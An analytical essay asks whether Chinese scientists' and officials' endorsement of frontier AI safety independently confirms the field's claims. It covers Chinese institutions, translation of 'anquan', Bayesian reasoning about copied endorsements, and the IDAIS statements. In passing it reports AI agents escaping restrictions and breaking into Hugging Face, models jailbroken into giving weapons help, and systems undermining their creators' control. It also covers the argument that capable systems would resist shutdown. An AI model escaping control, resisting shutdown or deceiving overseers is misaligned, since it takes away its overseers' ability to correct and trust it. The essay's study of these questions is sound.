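# Chinese engagement with frontier AI safety, and whether it independently confirms the field's claims

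## The Chinese groups involved and the question about them

Frontier AI safety is the study of severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and of ways to reduce those risks. The field developed mainly in the United States and Britain, with money from a small number of donors. Since 2023, Chinese scientists, companies and state bodies have signed statements on extreme risks, made safety pledges, launched a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes and written some of the risks the field studies into official documents. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, quoted and disputed the line that year.

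If Clark is right, a large group of people with little stake in the Western field has examined its claims and reached similar conclusions. Their agreement would matter a good deal because of how the field is funded.

The claims mostly concern two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do serious harm, chiefly with weapons or through cyberattacks. In September 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot was reviewing its Kimi models after researchers got them to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it, which can happen even if nobody intends harm. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their restrictions and broke into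 Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard. That case was mild because people stopped the agents, but the field worries that nobody could stop more capable systems.

The central claim of frontier AI safety is that the dangers from powerful AI systems could become severe enough, and soon enough, to justify work on them now. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2024) noted that AI researchers were divided over whether powerful systems could ever threaten humanity and, if so, when.

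### Why growth in the West settles little

The largest donor to the field is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organisation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its giving to technical AI safety alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. (The letter's headline figure of over $1 billion covers everything the organisation supports, malaria vaccines and farm animals included.)

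A sceptic can argue that the growing number of safety institutes, papers and fellowships doesn't show that serious people have examined the risks and found them real, because $157 million pays for a lot of papers whatever their merits. The money also funds careers. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now takes several cohorts a year of around 100. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the biggest AI companies and in government institutes. So when a company's safety team and a government institute agree about a risk, some of the people agreeing may have trained in the same programme, funded by the same donor.

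People inside the field worry about this too. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, estimated that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He worries that a dominant funder's blind spots spread to its grantees, and that the funder shapes which causes and organisations anyone evaluates at all. Lewars declares a conflict of interest, since he advises major donors and runs a fund of his own. He is not a sceptic about AI risk, and he wants several funders of Coefficient Giving's size where there is now one.

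None of this makes the claims false. A donor who was right early would also leave behind a field full of its own grantees. Berger, who runs the funder and so is not a neutral witness, recalls doubting that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought, then changing his mind as measured AI capabilities kept rising. But with that much money behind it, the field would probably have grown whether or not its claims were sound, so its growth is weak evidence about them. Better evidence would come from people the donors neither paid nor picked, and China is the obvious place to look for them.

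### The Chinese actors

Academics have more say in Chinese AI policy than Western readers might expect. Technology executives dominate the American debate, but in China, as Sheehan explains, scholars fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them when drafting policy. The same few professors therefore come up repeatedly.

The most eminent is Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Born in China, Yao spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize) and returned in 2004. Graduates of the selective undergraduate class he created have founded some of China's leading AI start-ups. He is also the bluntest of the group, and told a Shanghai conference in 2024, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren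 and Guest, 2025) quotes the speech at length.

Two more of the scientists have Tsinghua ties. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chaired the Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee that called in 2021 for AI to remain "always under human control". Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, founded the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Yao advised the international scientific report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned and which was published in May 2024. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models. Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and argued at the same 2024 conference for an urgent shift of AI research toward safety. Senior scientists there did not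 all agree, and Gao Wen, a prominent computer scientist at Peking University, described human-level AI as a distant prospect.

Three institutions conduct or host much of this work. Tsinghua is the hub, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the Western institutes, lists a Tsinghua address and telephone number. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state backing and publishes more technical safety research than almost any other Chinese institution. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also government-backed, hosted a full-day forum in June 2023 at which leading Chinese computer scientists discussed frontier risks with Western colleagues. The United States has since placed the academy on its Entity List, which subjects foreign organisations to American export restrictions. All three institutions are close to the state. Singer and colleagues point out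 that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national objectives.

The government side has two chains of command. One runs from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which wrote the country's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI and works through TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator has held back from new binding laws since its generative AI rules and has kept its influence through TC260's regular updates to the AI Safety Governance Framework, which catalogues AI risks and measures against them. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that TC260 has also set up a dedicated AI safety working group.

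The other chain runs from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank that also tests AI models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT recruits companies for its tests through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body under the ministry's guidance. The two chains compete for influence over AI policy but sometimes act together, as in May 2026, when the regulator, the ministry and China's economic planning agency jointly issued a policy on AI agents.

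The companies answer to both. Six of them matter most here:

- Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai and makes the GLM models
- DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025
- Alibaba, with its Qwen models
- Moonshot, with Kimi
- MiniMax
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and of the chatbot Doubao

Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, judged the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot nearly as powerful as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Most new public-facing models must pass a set of official tests before release. The companies also help write the tests. Colville found that ten of the seventeen firms that signed an industry safety pledge in December 2024 had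 contributed to the regulator's standards for generative AI.

Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, fits none of these categories. It publishes an annual report on the state of AI safety in China and a regular English newsletter, and it runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. It also takes part in the work it reports on. It hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and its researcher Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of what English-language readers know about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI, which wants to see more of this work. That is a reason to check how it selects its facts, but not to distrust the facts themselves.

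### One word for safety and security

The meaning of much of the Chinese record depends on how one translates *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". In July 2024 a major policy blueprint from the Communist Party's leadership called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which can mean "establish a system for supervising AI safety" or "establish a system for supervising AI security". An English reader who sees "safety" will probably imagine a regulator that checks whether powerful models could cause a disaster. One who sees "security" might think of protection against hackers, or of keeping forbidden political content out of chatbots. The Party's English version uses "safety", and Sheehan thought the context supported a broad reading like this, since the line follows others on food, drugs and biosecurity. But it also comes directly after a call for stronger cybersecurity, and an official explainer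 covered employment and privacy without mentioning the extreme risks that concern the Western field.

Translators choose between "safety" and "security" case by case, sometimes within one document. The association's founding initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages, uses the phrase 人工智能安全技术 in two paragraphs. In the English text, it appears as "AI safety technologies" in one and "AI security research" in the other.

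A more recent case shows how easily the choice of translation could mislead someone counting Chinese safety teams from English headlines. In August 2026, ByteDance was reported to have created a new top-level department. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) used "safety", while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* used "AI data and security". Concordia AI listed it as "Bytedance's new safety department". Yet the work that TechNode describes is sourcing, generating, cleaning and checking training data, which need not have anything to do with misuse or loss of control.

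The political sense of the word has the most regulation behind it. In March 2025 the cyberspace regulator released standards that require developers to test their models against a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Colville reports that violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. One of the sample questions circulated alongside the standards is about Taiwan's democratisation, and Zhipu's model replied that "there is no such thing" in Taiwan, which presumably counts as a safe answer. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, likewise traces the standards to the leadership's concern about content the Party finds objectionable. A Chinese document can therefore use the word *anquan* throughout without endorsing anything the Western field believes.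 It is relevant evidence only where it names the danger, such as help with biological weapons or a system that escapes its operators.

### Whether China is really outside

The sceptic's explanation, that people take up AI safety concerns for money, does look as if it should fail in China, where hardly anyone will pay them to. Independent AI safety work there has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. The country has 539 billionaires by Forbes's count, but no equivalent of Coefficient Giving has emerged. Part of the reason is a 2016 law that puts charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, which wants private donors to help deliver public services, not set their own agendas. Young Chinese people who worry about AI risk also face pressure to find a "real" job.

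Chinese institutions may still lack independence in other ways. The state funds them and has its own reasons to join the conversation. Sheehan noted that Chinese officials fear exclusion from international rule-making and that signing a declaration on AI risk was one way to stay involved. Chinese and Western researchers may also share ideas without sharing funders. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* documents that Western essays on advanced AI circulate freely in China, and Singer and colleagues present the country's new association as a case of international ideas spreading into a different political system. A Chinese scientist persuaded by a Western paper has made a judgement, possibly a very good one, but has not reached the conclusion independently.

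It is also unclear how far the two sides agree. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's founder, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Chan thinks the Chinese have "a different set of worries", mainly political and social, and that Chinese companies regard runaway AI progress as a long way off because they are short of computing power. Their accounts may differ because Tse was speaking of experts and Chan mostly of policymakers and companies.

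The question has two parts. Does agreement from Chinese scientists, companies and officials, most of whom Western donors never paid, count for more than agreement from the people those donors did pay? And judging by their funding, their careers and what they have read, how many of the Chinese actors are outside the Western field at all?

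## When agreement between two groups counts as independent confirmation

### What an endorsement endorses

A Chinese professor who signs a warning about extreme AI risk could be supporting any of three claims. The most modest is the field's central claim, that the risks are real enough to justify work now. The second is that the field's methods, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or training them to refuse harmful requests, reduce those risks. The most ambitious is that AI safety is a mature science, with settled concepts, testable predictions, and measurements that rival laboratories can reproduce.

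Agreement about the risks is weak evidence about whether the methods work or how mature the science is. A doctor in 1800 could correctly warn that typhus killed people and still treat it by bleeding them, which didn't help. Even a mature science can lack a method people want. Seismologists understand earthquakes well but can't predict the day one will strike.

A warning about AI might even count slightly against the methods, because a scientist who trusted the existing safeguards would have less reason to sign it. Using the methods also doesn't imply belief in the risks. The training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from discussing Taiwan, so a Chinese company that has to pass official content tests would want such training even if it didn't believe in the risks.

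The claim that the field is mature is the hardest to support by endorsement. A ministry can found an institute because a subject is important, or because other governments have founded one, and neither reason shows that anyone understands the subject yet. A Chinese laboratory repeating a Western experiment and getting the same result would be stronger evidence.

An endorsement is also weaker evidence of agreement when the statement is vague, because more people can sign it without sharing the field's view. For example, someone who thinks the danger is a century away can still agree that AI "may pose serious risks".

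### How much an endorsement is worth

Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists mostly address the claim that the risks are real. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a party's endorsement supports that claim. It is the probability that the party would endorse the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the party would endorse it if it were false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before the endorsement by this ratio gives the odds after it, so an endorsement with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

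Suppose a Western panel of experts would endorse the claim with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.) The panel is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. A reader who began undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75, when the panel endorses the claim.

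If a Chinese panel with the same two probabilities then examines the question for itself and also endorses the claim, the odds triple again to 9 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.9. A sceptic who started at 0.05 would move to 0.14 after the Western endorsement and 0.32 after the Chinese one. Two endorsements of this quality should make the sceptic much less confident that the claim is false, though they should still think it probably is.

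All of this assumes that the Chinese panel judged the claim independently. Suppose that half the time it repeats the Western panel's verdict and otherwise judges for itself. Once the Western panel has endorsed the claim, the probability that the Chinese panel also endorses it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, down from 3 when the panel judged independently. The Chinese panel's endorsement therefore raises the odds from 3:1 to only 4:1, and the undecided reader ends with a probability of 0.8 that the claim is true.

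| How often the Chinese panel repeats the Western one | Chance it agrees if the claim is true | Chance it agrees if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| Half the time | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 90% of the time | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.76 |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

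Copying does the most harm when the claim is false. A panel that copies half the time is a third more likely to endorse a true claim than a fully independent panel, but three times as likely to endorse a false one. Large numbers of signatures only partly make up for this. It would take 26 panels that copy 90% of the time to provide as much evidence as one that never copies, even if each decided separately when to copy.

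The same calculation applies to a hypothetical Chinese panel that has never met the Western panel, read its work or taken its money. Half the time, this panel would sign whether or not the claim was true, because a signature helps its government get a seat in international talks. (Sheehan described Chinese officials with roughly this motive.) It would endorse the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, so its ratio is again 1.33. Separate funding alone therefore doesn't make an endorsement informative. Copying and diplomatic motives can also lower the ratio together. A panel that copies 30% of the time, and has a 30% chance of signing for diplomatic reasons when it doesn't copy, has a ratio of about 1.32.

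In one respect, a diplomatic motive weakens evidence more than copying does. A signature given for diplomatic reasons is weak evidence even if nobody else has signed. A copied verdict is as good evidence as the original for someone who hasn't heard the original, and becomes a problem only when a reader counts both.

Agreement about the risks is not by itself evidence that the field's methods work. If the panel would agree about the risks with probability 0.6 whether or not the methods work, the ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1, so its agreement doesn't change the probability that they work.

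### Followers who check

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave a general version of the argument about copying. He asked how a novice who can't follow the technical arguments could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Counting the other experts on each side can mislead, as Goldman showed with the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. The disciples are exactly as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but hearing from a thousand of them gives the novice no more reason to believe him than hearing from the guru alone.

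Goldman asks whether the follower is more likely to agree with the leader when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong. If not, he calls the follower a "non-discriminating reflector", and the follower's opinion adds nothing to the leader's. This holds even if the follower agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, so dissent alone doesn't make a follower independent.

Frequent agreement doesn't make two groups dependent either. Two people who can both see a clock will agree about the time without consulting each other. In the example of the two panels, the undecided reader should at first give the Chinese panel a 0.4 chance of endorsing the claim. That chance rises to 0.5 once the Western panel has endorsed it, because the claim now looks more likely to be true, even though neither panel has influenced the other. The relevant kind of independence holds the truth of the claim fixed. If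 the claim is false, the question is whether one panel's mistake makes the other's more likely.

Goldman allowed that some followers do add evidence. A person might hear an expert's reasons, think of objections the expert never considered, find that the objections fail, and only then agree. A Chinese scientist who accepted a Western argument after trying hard to refute it would be an example.

Other philosophers think Goldman still gave followers too little credit. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejected the principle behind the guru case, argued that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption, and offered a qualified defence of counting experts. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains the central idea that knowing whom to trust is itself a skill. Many climate scientists accept findings from colleagues in other specialities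 without checking them, but they chose to believe those colleagues over the dissenters and are well placed to do so.

Alexandra found this persuasive for scientists but not when Coady extended it to rumours. People pass on rumours that seem plausible to them, and a group with shared false beliefs will find false rumours plausible. Rumours within a workplace tend to be accurate, which Alexandra suggests is because the staff care about the answer, one of them usually knows it, and everyone has learned whose stories to ignore.

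Those conditions hold only partly for AI risk. Chinese computer scientists care about the subject and can surely tell a competent machine-learning researcher from a crank. But nobody can check whether a future system will escape its operators, and few people have a long record of correct forecasts about this. Coady's argument therefore supports giving more weight to Chinese scientists' judgments about which experiments to trust than to their judgments about which forecasts to trust.

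Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, made a related objection in 2013. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, explains it with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement still adds some support if he checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she was good at logic, and that it adds nothing only if he parroted her.

Agreement can also have value when both parties have read the same source. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt's Portuguese-language overview of the debate, illustrates Lackey's view with two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Both rely on the book, but each also uses their own expertise to judge it, so hearing from both gives a novice more reason to believe the conclusion than hearing from one.

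Barnett accepts much of this but wants a stricter test. He thinks Chad's agreement counts only to the extent that an observer couldn't have predicted it from Beth's answer. If Chad double-checks every answer he steals from her but never changes one, his checking adds no evidence for anyone who knows this about him. His agreement does count if he catches half of her mistakes.

Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, so the odds on her answer are 5 to 1. Chad checks her work, always keeping her right answers and keeping half her wrong ones. Because he is twice as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, his agreement doubles the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. If he had solved the problem alone and was as good as Beth, their agreement would have raised the odds to 25 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If he had copied her answer without checking it, the odds would have stayed at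 5 to 1.

Barnett also considers the case where Chad checks only Beth's reputation. The observer then learns only that Chad thinks well of Beth. Once the observer knows that, the evidence would be the same even if Chad missed the exam. Similarly, if a Chinese institute is already known to admire a Western laboratory's work, its later agreement with that laboratory adds little new information.

Goldman and Lackey are closer than they look, since both give credit to a follower who checks. Barnett's version is the most useful in practice because it gives you something specific to look for, a real chance that the follower would have disagreed.

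It also catches dependence between people who have had no contact. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn tells male chickens from female ones by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn judges a chicken female and everyone else judges it male, the two answers are equally likely to be right. Everybody who goes by the strut makes the same mistakes about the same chickens, even if they have never met.

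This matters for loss of control, where much of the case rests on argument. A common argument holds that a capable system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards. A researcher in Beijing and another in California could each come up with this argument independently. If it is flawed, they would both be wrong for the same reason.

### When the evidence is varied

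Scientists often trust a result more when several different methods produce it. A reading from a mercury thermometer is more believable if an infrared one agrees, because a fault in the glass wouldn't affect the infrared sensor. The philosopher William Wimsatt groups such practices under the name "robustness". He argues that they all aim to separate what is real from what is a product of one method, and that they all require the methods to be at least partly independent.

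Different methods don't necessarily provide independent evidence, though people easily confuse the two. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that relies on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent. They argue that such differences alone don't justify a robustness argument, which treats agreement between lines of evidence as added support for a claim. A Chinese laboratory might test a Chinese model with its own staff and equipment but use a translated Western test. If the original test gives false alarms, the translated one probably will too.

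Training can produce the same problem in people. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who see a problem differently. He compares ten identical experts who each decide alone to one person who checks the same evidence ten times. Experts who learned the same skills from the same teachers at the same institution will probably share a perspective, even if they think for themselves. He thinks varied groups are less likely to accept a false claim because they can challenge it in more ways.

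Wright also shows that independence alone proves nothing, and he rejects a published proof that more autonomous groups are always more reliable. For example, two panels that decide by tossing coins are completely independent, but their decisions are useless. He doesn't recommend isolation either, because two experts with different knowledge can sometimes work together to rule out mistakes that neither could rule out alone.

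When Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue a joint statement, each side has heard the other's case before signing, so it would be a mistake to count the statement as two independent verdicts, one from each country. The discussion may well improve the conclusion, though, and a reader could reasonably trust the joint statement more than either side's draft.

Under some conditions, varied evidence confirms a claim less than repeated evidence from one source, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). This happens because we often don't know whether a source is reliable, and consistent answers from one source are evidence about its reliability as well as about the claim.

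In a simple model of this kind, a reliable source always gives the right answer and an unreliable one answers at random. Say any given source has a 0.3 chance of being reliable, and unreliable sources say yes 20% of the time. Consider two yeses from separate tests of a claim:

- If one source ran both tests, the chance of two yeses is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.328 when the claim is true and 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028 when it is false. The ratio is 11.7.
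- If two unconnected sources ran one test each, the chance is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)² = 0.194 when the claim is true and (0.7 × 0.2)² = 0.0196 when it is false. The ratio is 9.9.

The single source gives stronger evidence because an unreliable source would rarely say yes twice by luck, so two yeses are good evidence that the source is reliable. If unreliable sources said yes half the time, the pair would give stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3.4 compared with 2.7 for the single source.

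Repeated agreement from one group is stronger evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups only when the group is unlikely to agree carelessly and judges the question afresh each time. Signed statements usually meet neither condition. It is easy to agree that AI should be safe, and a group that repeats last year's wording may not have reconsidered the question. For most endorsements, then, two unconnected groups agreeing is better evidence than one group agreeing twice. A laboratory that ran a new and difficult experiment every year could be an exception.

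### Four tests for an endorsement

These arguments suggest checking four things before treating anyone's agreement as confirmation: whether the parties share a source, who selected the endorsers, whether they had a motive to agree that was unrelated to whether the claim is true, and whether they ever reject the claims they are offered.

A test for a common source is whether both endorsements would lose their support if one paper, experiment or argument turned out to be wrong. Some Chinese and Western organisations are linked by money or shared staff, and those links are worth tracing, but shared reading can matter just as much. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for two people in one field to have learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Finding a common source should lower the weight given to the second endorsement, but not to zero if the second party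 checked the source and could have rejected it.

Selection can ruin the evidence even when every signatory is honest, well informed and independent. Say an organiser approaches ten scientists, each of whom would sign with probability 0.6 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, and four sign. Each signature is three times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who sees only the four signatures would multiply the odds by 81 and go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.99. Each of the six refusals is half as likely if the claim is true (0.4 against 0.8). Including them reduces the multiplier to about 1.3, so the reader should end up at 0.56.

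Published statements list the people who signed but almost never those who declined. Sometimes an organiser invites only people who already agree, so there may be no refusals to find. The signatures then show that some people in China agree with the statement, but not what Chinese scientists in general think.

On motive, Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found that among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of the gap could arise because companies pay for studies of their more promising drugs. Even so, a reader who knows the 5% figure should learn rather little from another company-sponsored study that avoids an unfavourable conclusion.

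Alexander Guerrero suspects that, most of the time, every expert available to us may be biased or have interests that differ from ours. Western researchers have funding to protect, and Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to outsiders for this reason. Chinese officials have diplomatic aims, and Chinese companies have regulators to please. It is therefore more useful to ask which way each group's motives would bias its claims than to look for a group with no interests.

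A motive to stay silent weakens the evidence much less than a motive to sign does. Suppose half of the Chinese scientists who would otherwise endorse the claim stay silent to protect their careers. The chance of a signature falls from 0.6 to 0.3 if the claim is true and from 0.2 to 0.1 if it is false, so a signature is still three times as likely if the claim is true. Silence becomes weaker evidence against the claim, though, because some of the silent scientists agree with it.

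Finally, an endorsement is stronger evidence when the endorser has turned other claims down. Suppose that half the claims put to an organisation are true and that it signs 95% of them all. Even if it signs every true claim, it must also sign 90% of the false ones, so the ratio of those two rates can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A selective scientist who endorses only 30% of true claims and 5% of false ones would miss most of what is true, but each endorsement would have a ratio of 6, twice that of the panels in the first example. When 17 Chinese companies sign the same safety pledge, it helps to know whether any of them asked for changes or refused a stronger version.

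The refusals also have to be for relevant reasons. Barnett describes a version of Chad who rolls a die before each question and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her one time in six, but his answers still add no information to hers. A ministry that declines to endorse a statement because of a diplomatic quarrel that week is behaving much like Chad. It would be more informative if a scientist had refused one draft of a warning about loss of control because it overstated the evidence, then signed a later draft.

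## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

The best-known Chinese endorsements of frontier AI safety are signatures on statements that Western scientists also signed. The shortest, from 2023, states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several hundred AI researchers signed it, and Singer and colleagues note that they included senior Chinese figures. Signing it commits a person to rather little, because it gives no probability, date or cause, and according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) it doesn't explicitly refer to loss of control.

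The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced longer and more specific texts. At these meetings, Chinese and Western scientists discuss AI risks for a few days and then sign a statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a Western non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, organises the series.

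### Five meetings

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang founded. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text, which covers almost every danger the field discusses. The signatories worried about misinformation, terrorists building weapons of mass destruction, and systems that "escape human control altogether". They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

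The scientists wanted governments to register powerful models, require independent audits and define red lines. Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

The Chinese version is slightly stronger than the English. Where the English has "may pose an existential risk", the Chinese uses 将, which normally means "will".

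The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, turned the idea of red lines into a list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
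- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Loss of control had become the main subject. Only the line on weapons is plainly about misuse, since the one on cyberattacks covers attacks a system carries out by itself. Under the ambitious enforcement plan, a country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of its AI rules, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross the lines. The signatories also repeated the call to spend a third of research budgets on safety.

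The scientists met in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) repeated the Ditchley text's description of AI safety as a "global public good", but its institutional proposals were newer. States would agree on how to prepare for AI emergencies. Before releasing the most capable models, developers would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. New funds would pay for research into ways of checking the safety claims of companies and other states. The signatories wanted that research to be "funded by a wide range of governments and philanthropists" to keep it independent. Lewars has much the same worry about the field's dominant donor.

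The Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025 was about deception. The scientists who signed its statement said that some current AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

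The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mostly about misuse. The signatories predicted that, on current trends, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year". They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They asked for models to be tested before release, and for release to be delayed if a model's cyber abilities crossed a threshold. They wanted a legal compact to support this because they didn't think voluntary commitments were enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They mentioned loss of control only near the end of their statement, as one of the broader risks ahead.

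The London statement is directly relevant to several leading Chinese developers, which release open-weight models. Its signatories thought delays were particularly important for these models because nobody can recall them after release, and they wanted their developers to remove dangerous biological material from the training data.

The signatures on the Beijing and Shanghai statements support the claim that AI systems might escape human control, which is the more contested half of the field's case. Those on the London statement mainly support the claim that criminals and terrorists could use AI to do great harm. Chinese and American officials could both accept the second claim without believing anything unusual about AI, since neither government wants terrorists to have better weapons.

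The text also shows some haste. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the English original and the official Chinese translation. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The recommendations are the same in both, but few signatories seem likely to have compared them line by line.

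### Who signed from China

The list for Ditchley Park is in the CHAI release, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the website of the American research organisation FAR.AI, shows who signed in Venice. The series' own website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has lists for Beijing and Shanghai. Counted by where people work, the Chinese signatories were as follows. (Versions of the lists differ by a name or two.)

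| Meeting | All signatories | Based in China | Universities and academies | State-backed laboratories and CAICT | Companies and investors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Venice, 2024 | 33 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

These 44 signatures come from 25 people. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four statements, and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists both as London signatories too. Four others signed three statements each. Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying signed the last three of the four, starting in Beijing. Zeng Yi and Zhang HongJiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the first three but aren't on the Shanghai list.

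The repeat signatures add little. Yao helped to start the series in 2023 because he already thought the risks were serious, so anyone who knew that could have predicted his signature in 2026. The newcomers are more interesting. In Shanghai, eight of the fifteen Chinese signatories had not signed an earlier IDAIS statement, which gives some support to Concordia AI's view that the consensus is growing. (One of the eight was Brian Tse, Concordia AI's own founder.)

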